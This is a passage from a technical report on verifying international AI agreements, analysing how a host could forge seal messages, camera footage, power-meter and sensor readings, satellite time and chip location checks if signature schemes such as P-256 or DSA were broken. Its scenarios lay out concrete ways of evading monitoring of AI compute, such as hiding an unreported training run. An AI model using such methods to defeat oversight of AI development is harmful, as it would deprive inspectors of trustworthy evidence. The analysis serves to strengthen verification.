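Sandia added public-key signatures to a device that has to run for years on a battery because a dedicated chip uses little energy to make them. In *A Low-Power Design for an Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Chip*, Schroeppel, Draelos and colleagues (2002) estimated that their design would take 4.4 milliseconds to make a signature, drawing 150 milliwatts while signing and 6 microwatts while idle. At six messages a day, signing would use about 1.5 joules a year and idling about 190 joules.

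The 233-bit curve is small enough to fail in both case A and case B. The standard attack using ordinary computers takes about 2^116 operations, roughly 4,000 times fewer than for P-256 but still far too many to carry out. The seal is therefore in danger only if there is a better attack.

There is some doubt about case A. The curve is probably B-233, which appears in the title of a related Sandia software record. B-233 uses a different kind of arithmetic from P-256 that suits small circuits, and a new attack on P-256 might not work on it. But the NSA made no exception for such curves in its list, and an inspectorate has no good reason to rely on one being safe.

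Some seals may be even weaker. Sandia National Laboratories' *Public Key FPGA Software* makes signatures with a 163-bit elliptic curve. The standard attack on a curve of that size takes about 2^81 operations, which a wealthy state may already be able to carry out. Any seal that still uses this software needs replacing, whatever the December discoveries turn out to be.

The EOSS is in a better position in cases A and B. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), it authenticates data using 3-DES with 128-bit keys. 3-DES is an old shared-key cipher, so breaking public-key cryptography doesn't break it. The same slides show that the IAEA's 1998 requirements for electronic seals preferred public and private keys, a preference the EOSS didn't follow.

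Still, 3-DES is a poor long-term choice. Only 112 of the key's 128 bits are secret, and NIST has since retired the cipher. The seal may also stay in use for years. In *Lifecycle Study of the Electronic Optical Sealing System (EOSS)*, Smartt, Brotz and colleagues examined upgrades that would keep it usable for another decade.

### A forged "closed" message

Suppose that rack 12 has a generation 4 seal and that the host has already computed the private keys it needs. The seal sends a routine message every four hours, as the one described by Brotz and colleagues does. The night goes like this:

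| Time | What the seal sends | What headquarters receives |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 4816: closed | 4816: closed |
| 02:14 | 4817: opened | Nothing |
| 02:50 | 4818: closed again | Nothing |
| 04:00 | 4819: closed | 4817: closed (forged) |

The host deletes the messages from 02:14 and 02:50. At 04:00 it takes the genuine routine message, changes its number from 4819 to 4817, and signs and encrypts the result. It can leave everything else in the message unchanged, including the seal's temperature, battery voltage and time, so even the clock's drift looks right. Headquarters receives consecutive numbers, plausible readings and a valid signature.

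With a generation 1 seal, the host could delete the same two messages but couldn't renumber the third. Headquarters would receive message 4816 followed by 4819 and ask about the two missing messages. This is also true of generations 2 and 3, as long as the host hasn't obtained the encryption key.

After one forgery, the seal's counter is two ahead of the counter at headquarters, so the host has to intercept and renumber every later message. If a single genuine message gets through unchanged, its number won't match the one expected at headquarters.

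The seal also still holds the original record. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Remotely Monitored Sealing Array Software* (2012) describes a seal that stores fibre events in a separate part of its memory and can send the whole history on command. If headquarters asks for that history over the network, the host can forge the answer. An inspector who connects a reader directly to the seal will find that somebody opened it at 02:14. The translator may also hold the original messages, if the host intercepted them after the translator received them.

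The need to change the batteries limits how long the deception can last. The EOSS's main batteries last about two years and the Sealing Array's last four or five. If inspectors change the batteries themselves and read the seal's memory each time, they will discover that it was opened, although the chips may have been removed long before. Longer battery life would give inspectors fewer of these chances. *Energy Harvesting Remotely Monitored Sealing Array (RMSA) (Field Test Annual Report)*, by Smartt and Hammon, describes tests of solar cells meant to extend battery life.

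The host could try to get round this by replacing the seal. Sandia's training slides list a tampered clone among an adversary's possible tricks, and a clone is far more convincing if it has the right private key. The host could fill such a clone's memory with a clean history, and the clone would correctly answer challenges from an inspector's handheld reader. The inspector would then have to recognise the clone by its housing. The Sealing Array's housing has a swirl pattern, which inspectors can compare with earlier photographs, much as they do with passive seals.

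### Would it help to keep the public key private?

If the host can compute the private key from the public key, it is worth keeping the public key secret for generation 2 and 3 seals already in service. Encryption hides the public key from the host unless the inspectorate hands it over, so the inspectorate should stop sharing public keys and encryption keys until it can replace the signatures. The inspectorate would lose some of the benefits of joint use.

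Keeping public keys secret doesn't work for generation 4. The seal has to send public keys over the host's network before the two sides have an encryption key to hide them. Hiding the public key but leaving the signed messages readable isn't enough either, because ECDSA signatures on readable messages nearly reveal the key. Every seal may also store the signing authority's public key, which would make that key hard to keep secret for long.

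To hide everything properly, the inspectorate would have to load a secret encryption key into each seal by hand. But if it is loading secrets by hand anyway, it could use one to make a message authentication code (MAC) instead, and the host's ability to break public keys would no longer matter.

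## What shows that a camera feed is real?

A forged "closed" message from the seal on rack 12 doesn't help the host much if a camera in the aisle shows the door open at 02:14. The host also has to make convincing false pictures and, if the camera signs its pictures, sign the false ones with the camera's private key.

### Inside an IAEA camera

The IAEA's current cameras, part of its Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS), take still pictures at intervals ranging from one second to ten minutes or more, according to *Surveying safeguarded material 24/7* (Fournier, 2016). Stills save battery power and are easier to review than film. Long intervals work in a nuclear store, where moving anything takes a crane. A data centre would need more frequent pictures, because somebody can pull a server out of a rack in minutes.

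Sandia National Laboratories' *The NGSS, an Overview and Discussion* (2012) describes what happens to each picture:

1. The camera signs the picture with its own private key. The inspectorate runs the signing authority that certifies this key.
2. It encrypts the signed picture using AES with a 128-bit key and saves it on a memory card inside the camera.
3. A cabinet elsewhere on the site collects the picture over a connection that has its own encryption and authentication.
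4. The cabinet saves more copies, on a second memory card and on a pair of mirrored drives.

The camera's housing is a tamper-responding enclosure. Fournier mentions three layers of cryptographic protection without naming them. They are probably the signature, the picture's encryption and the protected connection.

The slides list the signature algorithm as "DSA2K", which presumably means DSA with a 2,048-bit key. DSA is on the NSA's list of algorithms to look for, and NIST stopped approving it for new signatures in 2023. A large quantum computer would break it, so these cameras fail in case B. Case A is less clear, because nobody has said publicly whether the December discoveries affect DSA. It relies on a problem similar to the one behind elliptic curves, and with 2,048-bit keys it works in a group of 224 or 256 bits, about the size of the curves now under suspicion.

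The IAEA may have changed the algorithm since 2012, but it does not appear to have published what its cameras use today. The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* mentions enhancing the NGSS to support changes in the agency's public-key infrastructure, but gives no details. The cameras are also getting old. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) expected the agency to need new ones from 2025, but the 2022–2023 programme planned to replace them after 2028. In January 2026, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still listed new capabilities for future cameras among the top priorities that need outside support.

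The camera's encryption probably wouldn't stop a forger, unlike the secret-key encryption in generation 2 and 3 seals. The camera stores up to four RSA certificates for encrypting its pictures, which suggests that it uses the recipient's public key. Anyone who knows that key could encrypt a false picture in the same way. In case B, the host could also decrypt the genuine pictures and see what it has to imitate.

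### The security cameras already in the building

Data centres already have security cameras, and an inspectorate could save money by using them. ONVIF, an industry body that sets standards for such cameras, has specified how they should sign video.

Compressed video is divided into groups, each consisting of a complete picture followed by frames that record only what has changed. Under ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026), the camera hashes the complete picture to get a value *a*. For each later frame *F* in the group, it computes H(*a*, H(*F*)), where H is the hash function, which ties the frame to that picture. The camera then signs a document containing these hashes, the group's start and end times, a running counter and the hash of the previous group's complete picture. Altering or reordering frames makes verification fail, and the hashes also reveal missing frames. ONVIF recommends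 signing at least every five seconds or so.

The signatures are embedded in the video, in frames that ordinary players ignore, so anyone can strip them out and the video will still play normally. The checking software will then report the video as "not signed", which an inspectorate should treat as an alarm.

ONVIF's *Security Baseline Specification* (2026) allows cameras to use RSA keys of 3,072 or 4,096 bits and keys on the elliptic curves P-256 and P-384. It contains no post-quantum scheme. A camera that signs with P-256 would fail in case A, and a camera that signs with any of these keys would fail in case B. The algorithm depends on the camera, so an inspectorate would have to check each model.

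According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, the final version of the standard should appear at the end of 2026, and until then no product can claim to conform to it. Some cameras already sign video by similar methods. Axis, a Swedish manufacturer, gives each camera its own signing key, stored in protected hardware.

These signatures were designed for an owner who wants to prove that footage is genuine, but here the owner is the party under suspicion. The host administers the cameras and can probably set their clocks. The manufacturer, which certifies the keys, may be based in the host's country. ONVIF allows users to install their own signing keys, so an inspectorate could certify the cameras itself, but it would then have to stop the host from changing the cameras' settings or opening them.

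### What does a forger need besides the key?

To hide the opening of rack 12, the host needs pictures that appear to show a quiet aisle from 02:14 to 02:50, and the easiest source is the same camera on another night. In *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance*, Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues compare this kind of replay to the film *Ocean's Eleven*, in which guards watch a recording of a vault while thieves empty it. A signed time would normally expose the replay, but a host with the private key can give an old picture a new time and sign it again.

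The false pictures still have to fit everything else the inspectorate knows:

- **Earlier pictures.** Random noise makes every genuine picture slightly different, so an exact copy of an old one would stand out. The host can add fresh noise, or use pictures that the inspectorate has never seen.
- **The scene.** If a technician left a ladder in the aisle at midnight, it has to be there at 02:14. A clock on the wall adds little, because the host can set it to any time.
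- **What comes afterwards.** If the host removes chips, it must either keep forging pictures or put convincing dummies in the rack. With good dummies, it can go back to sending genuine pictures at 02:50.
- **Other cameras.** Anyone who reaches the aisle has to come through a corridor. Baldwin and colleagues suggest placing cameras so that they appear in each other's view, which would force the host to forge several matching feeds.
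- **Other devices.** An electronic seal can trigger an NGSS camera when it opens, so the host has to remove both the seal's message and the picture.

Forgery takes more work with these checks in place, but a data hall at night is easy to fake. The lighting is fixed, there are few people, and one picture a minute is too few to follow the blinking of the servers' status lights.

The host may be able to fake the feed without the signing key, because the camera would also sign images of a photograph placed in front of its lens. Baldwin and colleagues propose shining coloured lights into the scene in an unpredictable pattern and checking that the pattern appears in the picture. In their test, a blue spot was clearly visible on a toolbox in a brightly lit room.

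The light pattern would help less if signatures were forgeable, because the design records the pattern in the data attached to each picture, and a host that can forge the signature can make up both the picture and the pattern. Headquarters could instead choose the pattern at the last moment, but if it sends the instruction over the host's network, the host may be able to read it. The host could then match any combination of lights by adding together pictures of the aisle taken in advance under each light.

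### How good is synthetic video?

Old footage can only show past events, but a video generator could show a new one, such as a technician carrying out a declared repair and leaving with empty hands.

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, tested whether people and software can recognise the output of seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips of people speaking. They correctly identified 52.6% of the fakes and 76.0% of the real clips.

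Clips generated from a real first frame matter most for surveillance, because a host can easily get a real picture of its own aisle. Viewers identified only 25.2% of the fakes that one generator, LTX 2.3, made this way. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

Software did somewhat better. Each detector's score is how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real clip, so guessing scores 50%. The best of nine detectors scored 69.7% overall. On the LTX clips that fooled people, three detectors scored between about 80% and 84%, so these clips contain traces that people can't see.

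The detectors scored low partly because they had been trained on an earlier collection of face manipulations. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best one on clips from a single newer generator, and it then scored at least 93% on three commercial generators it had not seen. But it scored about 70% on a fourth, and retraining on a different generator lowered its average score. An inspectorate can't count on having examples from the generator a host uses.

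A fixed camera in a data hall differs from a clip of someone talking because the inspectorate would have thousands of genuine pictures of the same aisle and could train a detector on them. But the host can test its fakes on any public detector before sending them, and it needs to change only a small part of a real picture. There seems to be little direct evidence on which side would win. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) calls the detection of generated video significantly underdeveloped. *Video Forgery Detection for Surveillance Cameras* (2025) warns that ordinary editing software can already put the integrity of surveillance footage in doubt.

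An unsigned feed that shows nothing wrong is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong, at least when the host is a state or a large AI company. Unsigned feeds might still reveal violations by a careless host or an employee acting alone. A feed that shows a violation is much stronger evidence, because a host has little reason to fabricate evidence against itself. The inspectorate could use that footage to justify a visit, but it couldn't prove to a third party that it hadn't made the footage itself. The same applies to a signed feed once its signatures can be forged.

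### Can sensor noise replace a signature?

The pixels in an image sensor don't all respond equally to light. One may read 1% too high and its neighbour 1% too low. The pattern differs from sensor to sensor and lasts for the life of the device. Forensic laboratories use this pattern to link pictures to cameras.

Geradts (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack*, sets out the method. The examiner smooths each picture with a filter and subtracts the result from the original, which leaves a residual made up mostly of noise. The examiner then estimates each pixel's deviation from many pictures:

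K = Σ(W × I) / Σ(I²)

Here I is the pixel's brightness in a picture and W is its residual. Suppose a pixel reads 1% too high, with residuals of 1 at a brightness of 100 and 2 at a brightness of 200. The formula gives (100 + 400) / (10,000 + 40,000) = 0.01, or 1%. Real residuals also contain random noise, which averages out over many pictures. To test a new picture, the examiner measures how strongly its residual matches the fingerprint.

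According to *Forensic Camera Identification* (2024), the method's use in court rests on a study of 1,053,580 pictures from about 6,896 cameras, which led to a recommended threshold of 60 for the match score. However, a later study found that the method does very badly on some camera models. For one Fujifilm X-T30, it correctly rejected only 0.8% of the pictures taken by other cameras of the same model. This would be a serious problem for an inspectorate that installs hundreds of identical cameras, because the host could buy another one and pass off its pictures as the inspectorate's.

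Processing inside the camera can cause such errors by adding the same artificial pattern to pictures from different devices. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found such patterns in several phone models and avoided the false matches by using raw images. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (2026) tested 30 recent phones and concluded that identification is still feasible with a better comparison method, though the sample was small. An inspectorate that chooses its own cameras could pick ones that do little processing.

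The IAEA has looked into this too. *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data* (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014) reported promising preliminary tests on pictures from NGSS cameras. The agency was interested partly because it sometimes connects analogue cameras, which can't sign their pictures. It also tested a chip that detects changes in the wiring between such a camera and the recorder. The chip can protect an unsigned signal inside a building but not on its way to another country.

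Someone with enough pictures from a camera can copy its fingerprint. They estimate K as the examiner does, multiply it by the brightness of an unrelated picture and add the result to that picture. Geradts simulated this 100 times, using only ten pictures from the target camera each time. Every forgery reached the threshold of 60, with no visible change to the picture. A host that carries an unsigned, unencrypted feed on its network would have thousands of pictures to work from.

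The copying can be detected because a copied fingerprint contains traces of the random noise in the pictures used to make it, which makes the forgery resemble those pictures too closely. Geradts's version of a test for this resemblance caught every forgery but wrongly flagged 5% of innocent pictures. However, the innocent pictures came from a different camera, and an inspectorate needs to distinguish forgeries from genuine pictures taken by the same camera. Genuine pictures also share a fingerprint with the earlier pictures, so the test might flag them too.

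The simulation used artificial sensors, and real ones are messier. The examiner also needs the pictures that the forger used, but a host that owns the camera could photograph a blank wall a few hundred times before the inspectorate arrives and never show anyone those pictures. Geradts considers it an open problem to detect fingerprints copied by generative models.

Sensor noise can help show which camera took a picture, but not when. A host that replays old pictures doesn't need to copy the camera's noise fingerprint, because the pictures already carry it. Sensor noise is useful as an extra check against a host that swaps cameras or sends crude fakes, but it can't replace a signature.

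### Live viewing, remote review and collection by hand

How much the host can do with forged signatures also depends on how the pictures reach the inspectorate.

**Live viewing** gives the host the least time to fake a response. An inspector watching from headquarters can ask a technician to open a particular rack or hold up a code, and the technician must do so within seconds. In tests by Shykula and colleagues, the fastest open generator took about three minutes to produce five seconds of video on one Nvidia H200, which is 36 times too slow for a live feed. An inspectorate shouldn't rely on this delay, since generators are getting faster and pasting a code onto real footage is much easier than generating a whole scene. Live viewing also covers only the hours when somebody is watching.

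Under **remote review**, inspectors receive the pictures over the network and look at them later. If the inspectorate accepts late deliveries, the host may have hours to prepare a forgery. According to Fournier, software first picks out movement for the inspectors to examine. This makes sense with so many pictures, but false pictures of an empty aisle might never reach a person. Inspectors could reduce the risk by also checking a random sample of the pictures without movement.

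**Collection by hand** depends least on signatures. An inspector who takes the memory card out of an NGSS camera gets pictures that have never crossed the host's network. If the housing is intact and the camera is the original one, the inspector has good reason to trust the pictures even if the signatures are forgeable. Comparing them with the pictures headquarters received would expose a forgery, provided the camera has not yet overwritten the originals. The copies in the cabinet are less reliable because they travelled through the building first. Sealed recorders kept on site would work the same way as the memory card.

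Collecting pictures by hand can't give a prompt warning, and it requires the host's cooperation. In December 2021, Iran agreed to let the IAEA replace damaged cameras at a site that makes centrifuges. But an Iranian official said the agency could not examine the pictures until sanctions were lifted, according to the US broadcaster TEGNA. An agreement on AI would therefore need to guarantee access to the stored pictures as well as permission to install the cameras.

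## What authenticates power meters, sensors, clocks and location checks?

Seals and cameras can show that nobody has moved the chips in rack 12, but not whether the chips are running. The inspectorate needs power meters and environmental sensors to tell that, and reliable clocks to know when each reading was taken.

Suppose a host runs 1,000 H100 chips overnight while reporting them as idle. At 40% of their rated speed, the chips perform about 4 × 10^17 operations a second. In seven hours they reach 10^22 operations, the size at which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires approval. Their servers draw roughly 1.2 megawatts when busy and perhaps a quarter of that when idle, so the host would have to understate the power readings by about 0.9 megawatts, and no one could measure the actual draw after the run ended.

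### Who runs the meter?

Large data centres already measure their own power, often rack by rack. The host owns these meters and holds their keys, so a valid signature shows only that the figure came from the host's equipment. The host can sign a false figure today, so it would gain nothing by breaking the signature scheme.

A company would find it harder to corrupt a utility's meter outside the fence. The utility bills from that meter and can compare its customers' total with what the substation delivered. But the meter measures only the whole site's power use. If the site draws 100 megawatts, the hidden run adds just under 1%. A good billing meter can register that, but a warm night could cause the same increase. The host could also power the hidden machines from its own generators. If the host is a state, it may own the utility too.

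According to Gstür and colleagues (2026), the standard protocols in substations authenticate measurements with secret-key algorithms that researchers believe are safe from quantum computers. That authentication would still work in case B unless the equipment used elliptic curves to agree on its secret keys.

A meter that the inspectorate installs could cover a single hall or row. Signatures matter most here, because the host carries the readings on its network but doesn't have the signing key. Baldwin (2015) writes in *Data Authentication for the Nondestructive Assay of Spent Fuel* that an inspector using an unattended instrument must know that the measurement came unaltered from the right instrument and that it concerns the right item. For a power meter the item is a cable, and a signature can't show that the host has laid a second cable.

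Baldwin also rejects "These are the numbers I was expecting" as grounds for accepting a result. A forger would send the expected numbers. In Baldwin's nuclear example, the operator has to declare a fuel assembly before seeing the measurement, so that it can't adjust the declaration to match the result. This rule would be less effective in a data centre, where the host can measure the same cable itself.

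### How smart meters protect their readings

Many utility meters use DLMS/COSEM, an international standard for exchanging metering data. Huang, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *The Implementation of an HSM-Based Smart Meter*, counted over 1,500 certified types of meter in more than 60 countries. The standard offers three "security suites", which the chipmaker NXP (2024) sets out in *Secure smart metering with NXP secure solutions*:

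- **Suite 0** uses only secret keys. The meter and the utility share a 128-bit key for AES-GCM, a method that encrypts a message and computes a MAC for it.
- **Suite 1** adds ECDSA signatures and elliptic-curve key agreement, both on P-256.
- **Suite 2** does the same on P-384, with 256-bit AES keys.

Suite 0 holds in both cases, while suite 1 signatures fail in case A and suite 2 signatures fail in case B. Huang and colleagues built a suite 1 prototype because they considered ECDSA the strongest authentication in the standard. Against a host that can compute private keys, though, the older suite 0 is the strongest, just as the first generation is the strongest of Sandia's seals. Most meters in service in 2023 supported suite 0.

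Whether a MAC from a suite 1 or 2 meter is safe depends on how the meter got its secret key. The utility can send the key encrypted under a master key that the meter already holds. If the two sides instead agree on a key using elliptic curves, as the prototype does, the MAC fails along with the signatures. An inspectorate could therefore use a newer meter safely if it loaded the master key by hand, sent all later keys under it and ignored the signatures.

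The standard's May 2025 edition, *DLMS/COSEM Architecture and Protocols*, also defines certificates that link a meter to its manufacturer and a central DLMS authority. An inspectorate that buys ordinary meters could use these certificates to help reject counterfeits, as long as the host can't forge the authority's signature.

SEALSQ's *Why Smart Metering Security Must Evolve Beyond PQC* reports that the standards body is finalising a post-quantum suite, suite 3, with ML-KEM and ML-DSA. SEALSQ sells post-quantum chips, so it stands to gain from the change, but the standards body's *Knowledge Hub* lists a 2025 position paper with a migration roadmap.

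### Britain's meter keys

Britain shows how much work such a migration involves. Smart DCC, a company licensed by the government, had connected 37.2 million meters to one national network by March 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2026* (2026). Version 3.3 of the Smart Energy Code Company's *GB Companion Specification*, which sets the rules for the meters' messages, uses P-256 throughout.

Messages that the specification classes as critical carry signatures. Others, presumably including ordinary readings, carry a message authentication code (MAC). The meter and the energy supplier each calculate the MAC's secret key from their own private key and the other's public key, so they never send it to each other.

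In a toy version, both sides know the numbers 5 and 23. The meter's private key is 3, and its public key is 10, the remainder when 5³ = 125 is divided by 23. The supplier's private key is 4, and its public key is also 4, because 5⁴ = 625 leaves a remainder of 4. The meter cubes the supplier's public key to get 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. The supplier raises the meter's public key to the fourth power to get 10,000, which also leaves 18. Both now have the secret number 18, which neither has sent. But a host that works out that 10 comes from 5³ can also calculate 18.

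The meter makes a key for each message by hashing the shared secret with the message's number and the identities of the sender and recipient. A forger who has the secret can make the same key, because the message header contains the number and identities.

Breaking P-256 would therefore break the British MACs as well as the signatures. A host that computed one meter's private key could forge that meter's readings, and a host that computed the supplier's private key could forge readings from all of that supplier's meters by combining the key with each meter's public key.

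Replacing a meter's keys remotely is also risky, because the meter accepts new keys only through a signed command, and the emergency recovery procedure uses a signature too. Anyone who can forge P-256 signatures can send that command and install their own keys. New keys have to be in place before such forgery becomes possible, or an engineer has to visit to install them.

Britain was still at an early stage in July 2026. The headlines of the Smart Energy Code Company's *Security Sub-Committee (SSC) Meeting 243* (2026) mention a new working group on post-quantum cryptography and a readiness programme whose business case was being prepared. The committee also heard about a "PQC Sidecar", which the headlines don't describe, though the name suggests extra equipment alongside the existing system.

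The National Cyber Security Centre's timetable for migrating to post-quantum cryptography runs to 2035 (*Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration*). Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) also expected that quantum computers could threaten the energy sector as early as 2035. Case A doesn't require a quantum computer, so a programme built around that date may be years too late.

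### Temperature, flow, vibration and door sensors

Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling sensors offer a check on the power meter. For water cooling, the calculation is:

heat (kilowatts) = 4.19 × flow (litres per second) × temperature rise (°C)

If the cooling water warms by 10°C, about 21 litres must flow each second to remove the hidden run's 900 kilowatts of heat. The pumps and fans also work harder, which vibration sensors may detect. A door sensor records when somebody could have entered.

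A host that forges power readings also has to make the other devices' readings consistent with them. If all the devices use the same signature scheme, a host that has broken it can forge readings from any of them. To make those readings consistent, it then needs only a good model of its own cooling plant, which it probably has.

Sandia's door switches and motion detectors share a platform with its seals. According to Brotz, they can make ECDSA signatures in software or on a dedicated processor. Many ordinary industrial sensors don't sign anything and just send a plain voltage or current to a controller, which passes the reading on.

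The controller may protect the onward connection with OPC UA, a common industrial protocol. The elliptic-curve version described by the OPC Foundation sets up its secret keys much as a generation 4 seal does, so a host that can compute private keys can defeat it the same way. The host can also change the voltage on the wire without breaking the cryptography.

Small devices that do sign often use a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and does the cryptography. NXP's secure elements for meters support ECDSA on both P-256 and P-384. Devices with these chips might therefore recover from case A with new keys and certificates, without new hardware, but they would still fail in case B.

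ECDSA can also fail on a small device without any advance in mathematics. Each signature needs a new secret number *k*. Working with remainders, the device computes *s* = (*h* + *r* × *d*) / *k*, where *h* is the message's hash, *r* is a public value derived from *k*, and *d* is the private key. If a poor random number generator produces the same *k* for two messages, anyone can calculate:

*k* = (*h*₁ − *h*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

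They can then put *k* back into the first equation and solve for *d*. Britain's specification avoids this by making *k* from a hash of the message and the private key, so each message gets a different *k* without a random number generator.

Many small devices can't take a new algorithm, because their cryptography may be built into the circuit or into software that nobody can change after manufacture. NXP's note describes field updates for one member of its family, the SE051. Limited memory and power are another obstacle. *LSEG* (2025) describes grid devices with only kilobytes of memory and milliwatts of power, and an ML-DSA signature takes at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for ECDSA on P-256.

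Even if a device has room for the update, the update has to reach it safely. Opening a tamper-responding enclosure to install the update erases the device's keys. A remote update needs authentication, and if the device checks it with the old signature scheme, a host that can forge those signatures could install its own software.

Upgrading a gateway, which collects readings from many sensors, avoids changing the sensors. *A Non-Invasive Cloud-Based Migration Strategy for Post-Quantum Cybersecurity in Smart HVAC Systems* (2026) takes this approach for heating and cooling equipment, with ML-KEM and ML-DSA on the gateway. This suits a building owner worried about outsiders, but an inspectorate worried about the owner would also have to protect every wire between the sensors and the gateway. NESO warns that post-quantum cryptography alone is not always the most effective fix for older energy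 systems, partly because it can be complex and expensive to deploy.

### Does the speed of light show where a chip is?

To check a chip's location by signal delay, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, whatever answered is at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

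Suppose a data centre is 100 kilometres from the server, and the answer takes 4 milliseconds, including the time to sign it. The chip can be no more than 600 kilometres away. If the host had moved it 5,000 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 33 milliseconds, however good the network is. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

Now suppose the host has computed the chip's private key from its public key. The host puts a copy of the private key in an ordinary computer at the declared site and routes the server's challenges there. The computer signs each challenge correctly and answers in 4 milliseconds. The server has accurately measured the distance to this computer, but the chip is running on another continent.

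Adding servers in other cities would locate the copy more precisely but would not reveal where the chip is. The host could hide 1,000 chips by computing 1,000 keys, or by computing only the manufacturer's certifying key if the server keeps no list of the chips' public keys.

The same check works with a MAC in place of the signature. It would still work in cases A and B if the manufacturer or inspectorate put the secret key into the chip securely, but the server would need a copy of every chip's key. It would still show only where the chip is, and only to within 600 kilometres.

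### Can a device trust satellite time?

The server in a location check needs only its own clock, but a meter that timestamps its readings needs a clock on the host's premises, which it may correct using satellite signals. Ordinary civilian GPS signals carry no authentication, so a host can imitate them with a small transmitter near the antenna.

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, began offering authenticated navigation messages as an operational service in July 2025. It uses MACs, but releases each secret key only after receivers have had time to collect the messages made with it:

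1. Galileo starts with a random key and hashes it repeatedly to make a long chain of keys. It uses the chain in reverse order, so anyone can hash a newly released key to get the previous one, but nobody can work out the next.
2. The satellites broadcast navigation data, including the time, with a MAC made from a key that they have not yet released.
3. About 30 seconds later, they broadcast that key, and the receiver uses it to check the MAC.
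4. The receiver hashes the key until it reaches an earlier one that it already trusts.

Once a key is public, anyone can make MACs with it. The receiver therefore needs an approximate time from another source to reject messages that arrive after the key's release.

Trust in the whole chain starts with a root key, which Galileo signs using ECDSA. The specification allows P-256 or P-521, and the service started with P-256. If the host can forge ECDSA signatures, it can make its own chain, sign the root key and broadcast whatever time it chooses. A receiver that already trusts a genuine chain is safer, but the host could announce a replacement chain and sign that too. Galileo protects new public keys with a tree of hashes, which would survive cases A and B, but the tree doesn't stop the host from computing the private key for a genuine public key.

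Even if the host can't forge the signature, it can record the genuine signal and play it back late, which makes the clock run slow. It can't make the clock run ahead because it doesn't have the future keys, and this limit is very important for freshness.

A host could fool a meter that relies entirely on satellite time and signs a reading every 15 minutes. At 22:00, with the chips idle, the host broadcasts a false time signal that runs at eight times normal speed. By 23:00 the meter's clock shows 06:00, and it has signed a whole night of low readings. The host then freezes the false time and trains a model for seven hours while releasing the stored readings on schedule, with genuine signatures and message numbers in order.

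A challenge from headquarters at 02:00 would expose this. The meter could also compare satellite time with its own internal clock and raise an alarm if the two disagree. If that clock were as steady as the Sealing Array's, the meter would not need satellite time between visits.

Under Britain's specification, a meter without a reliable clock doesn't check a certificate's dates when it receives new keys, so it can accept an expired certificate.

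The table assumes that the host can't steal secret keys and that nobody agreed on them using elliptic curves, except where it says so.

| Device | What it measures | Type of key | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's own meter | Power by rack or hall | The host's own | Host can already falsify | Host can already falsify |
| Suite 0 meter | Power | Shared secret | Holds | Holds |
| Suite 1 meter, using signatures | Power | P-256 | Forgeable | Forgeable |
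| Suite 2 meter, using signatures | Power | P-384 | Holds | Forgeable |
| British smart meter | Power | P-256 for signatures and for agreeing MAC keys | Forgeable | Forgeable |
| Sandia door or motion sensor | Entry or movement | ECDSA, probably on a small curve | Probably forgeable | Forgeable |
| Plain sensor behind a gateway | Temperature, flow or vibration | None before the gateway | Host can already falsify | Host can already falsify |
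| Chip answering a location check | Maximum distance from a server | The chip's private key | Forgeable if the curve is P-256 | Forgeable with RSA or any elliptic curve |
| Galileo receiver | Time | Released MAC keys, with a signed root key | Forgeable if the root signature uses P-256 | Forgeable |

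## Where do published plans for verifying AI agreements depend on signed data?

Researchers have published several plans that combine devices like these into a full system for verifying an AI agreement. Some specify the signatures they need. Others treat a sensor or an optical cable as physical evidence and do not explain how an inspectorate in another country would know that a reading is genuine.

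An inspectorate can have four kinds of reason to trust a report: an inspector may have read the device in person, the device may have signed the report, the device may have used a secret key that it shares with the inspectorate, or the inspectorate may hold a hash commitment. With a hash commitment, the inspectorate receives the hash of some data now and can ask the host for the data later. The host can't swap the data in the meantime, but a hash doesn't show who sent the data.

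### Signatures inside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use devices outside the chips (network taps and analogue sensors such as power meters), and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The last three depend much less on signatures. Whistleblowers would report in person at a building that the inspectorate guards, because the host might have tampered with their computers.

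As the report states, the chip layer depends heavily on signatures. Each chip runs only approved system software. For every job, this software signs a certificate stating which code and data produced the result. The chip can also count the certificates and sign the count together with a fresh challenge, to show that the host hasn't discarded any. A host that could forge these signatures could certify jobs that never ran and understate the count.

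In one variant, the inspectorate sends the chip a password when the chip starts up, and the chip stores it in memory that is erased if it loses power. If the chip can return the password later, it has stayed on since startup and still holds its certificates. This check would still work if signatures were broken, but only if the encryption protecting the password remained secure.

The report also suggests chips that slow down unless the inspectorate regularly sends them a signed licence. This is meant to make secret data centres useless. A host that could forge licences could run a secret site at full speed, and on-site checks wouldn't help because inspectors can't visit a site they don't know about.

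Petrie and Aarne's 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) relies on a secure processor outside the AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes an earlier version, in which the processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. An enclosure could protect against physical attacks by destroying the chip if somebody tampered with it. If the processor accepts licences or software updates over the network, it also needs a way to detect forged ones.

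*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes revoking stolen keys. This works against theft because the host doesn't have the replacement key. But revocation fails if the host can compute private keys from public ones, since it can then compute the replacement private key too.

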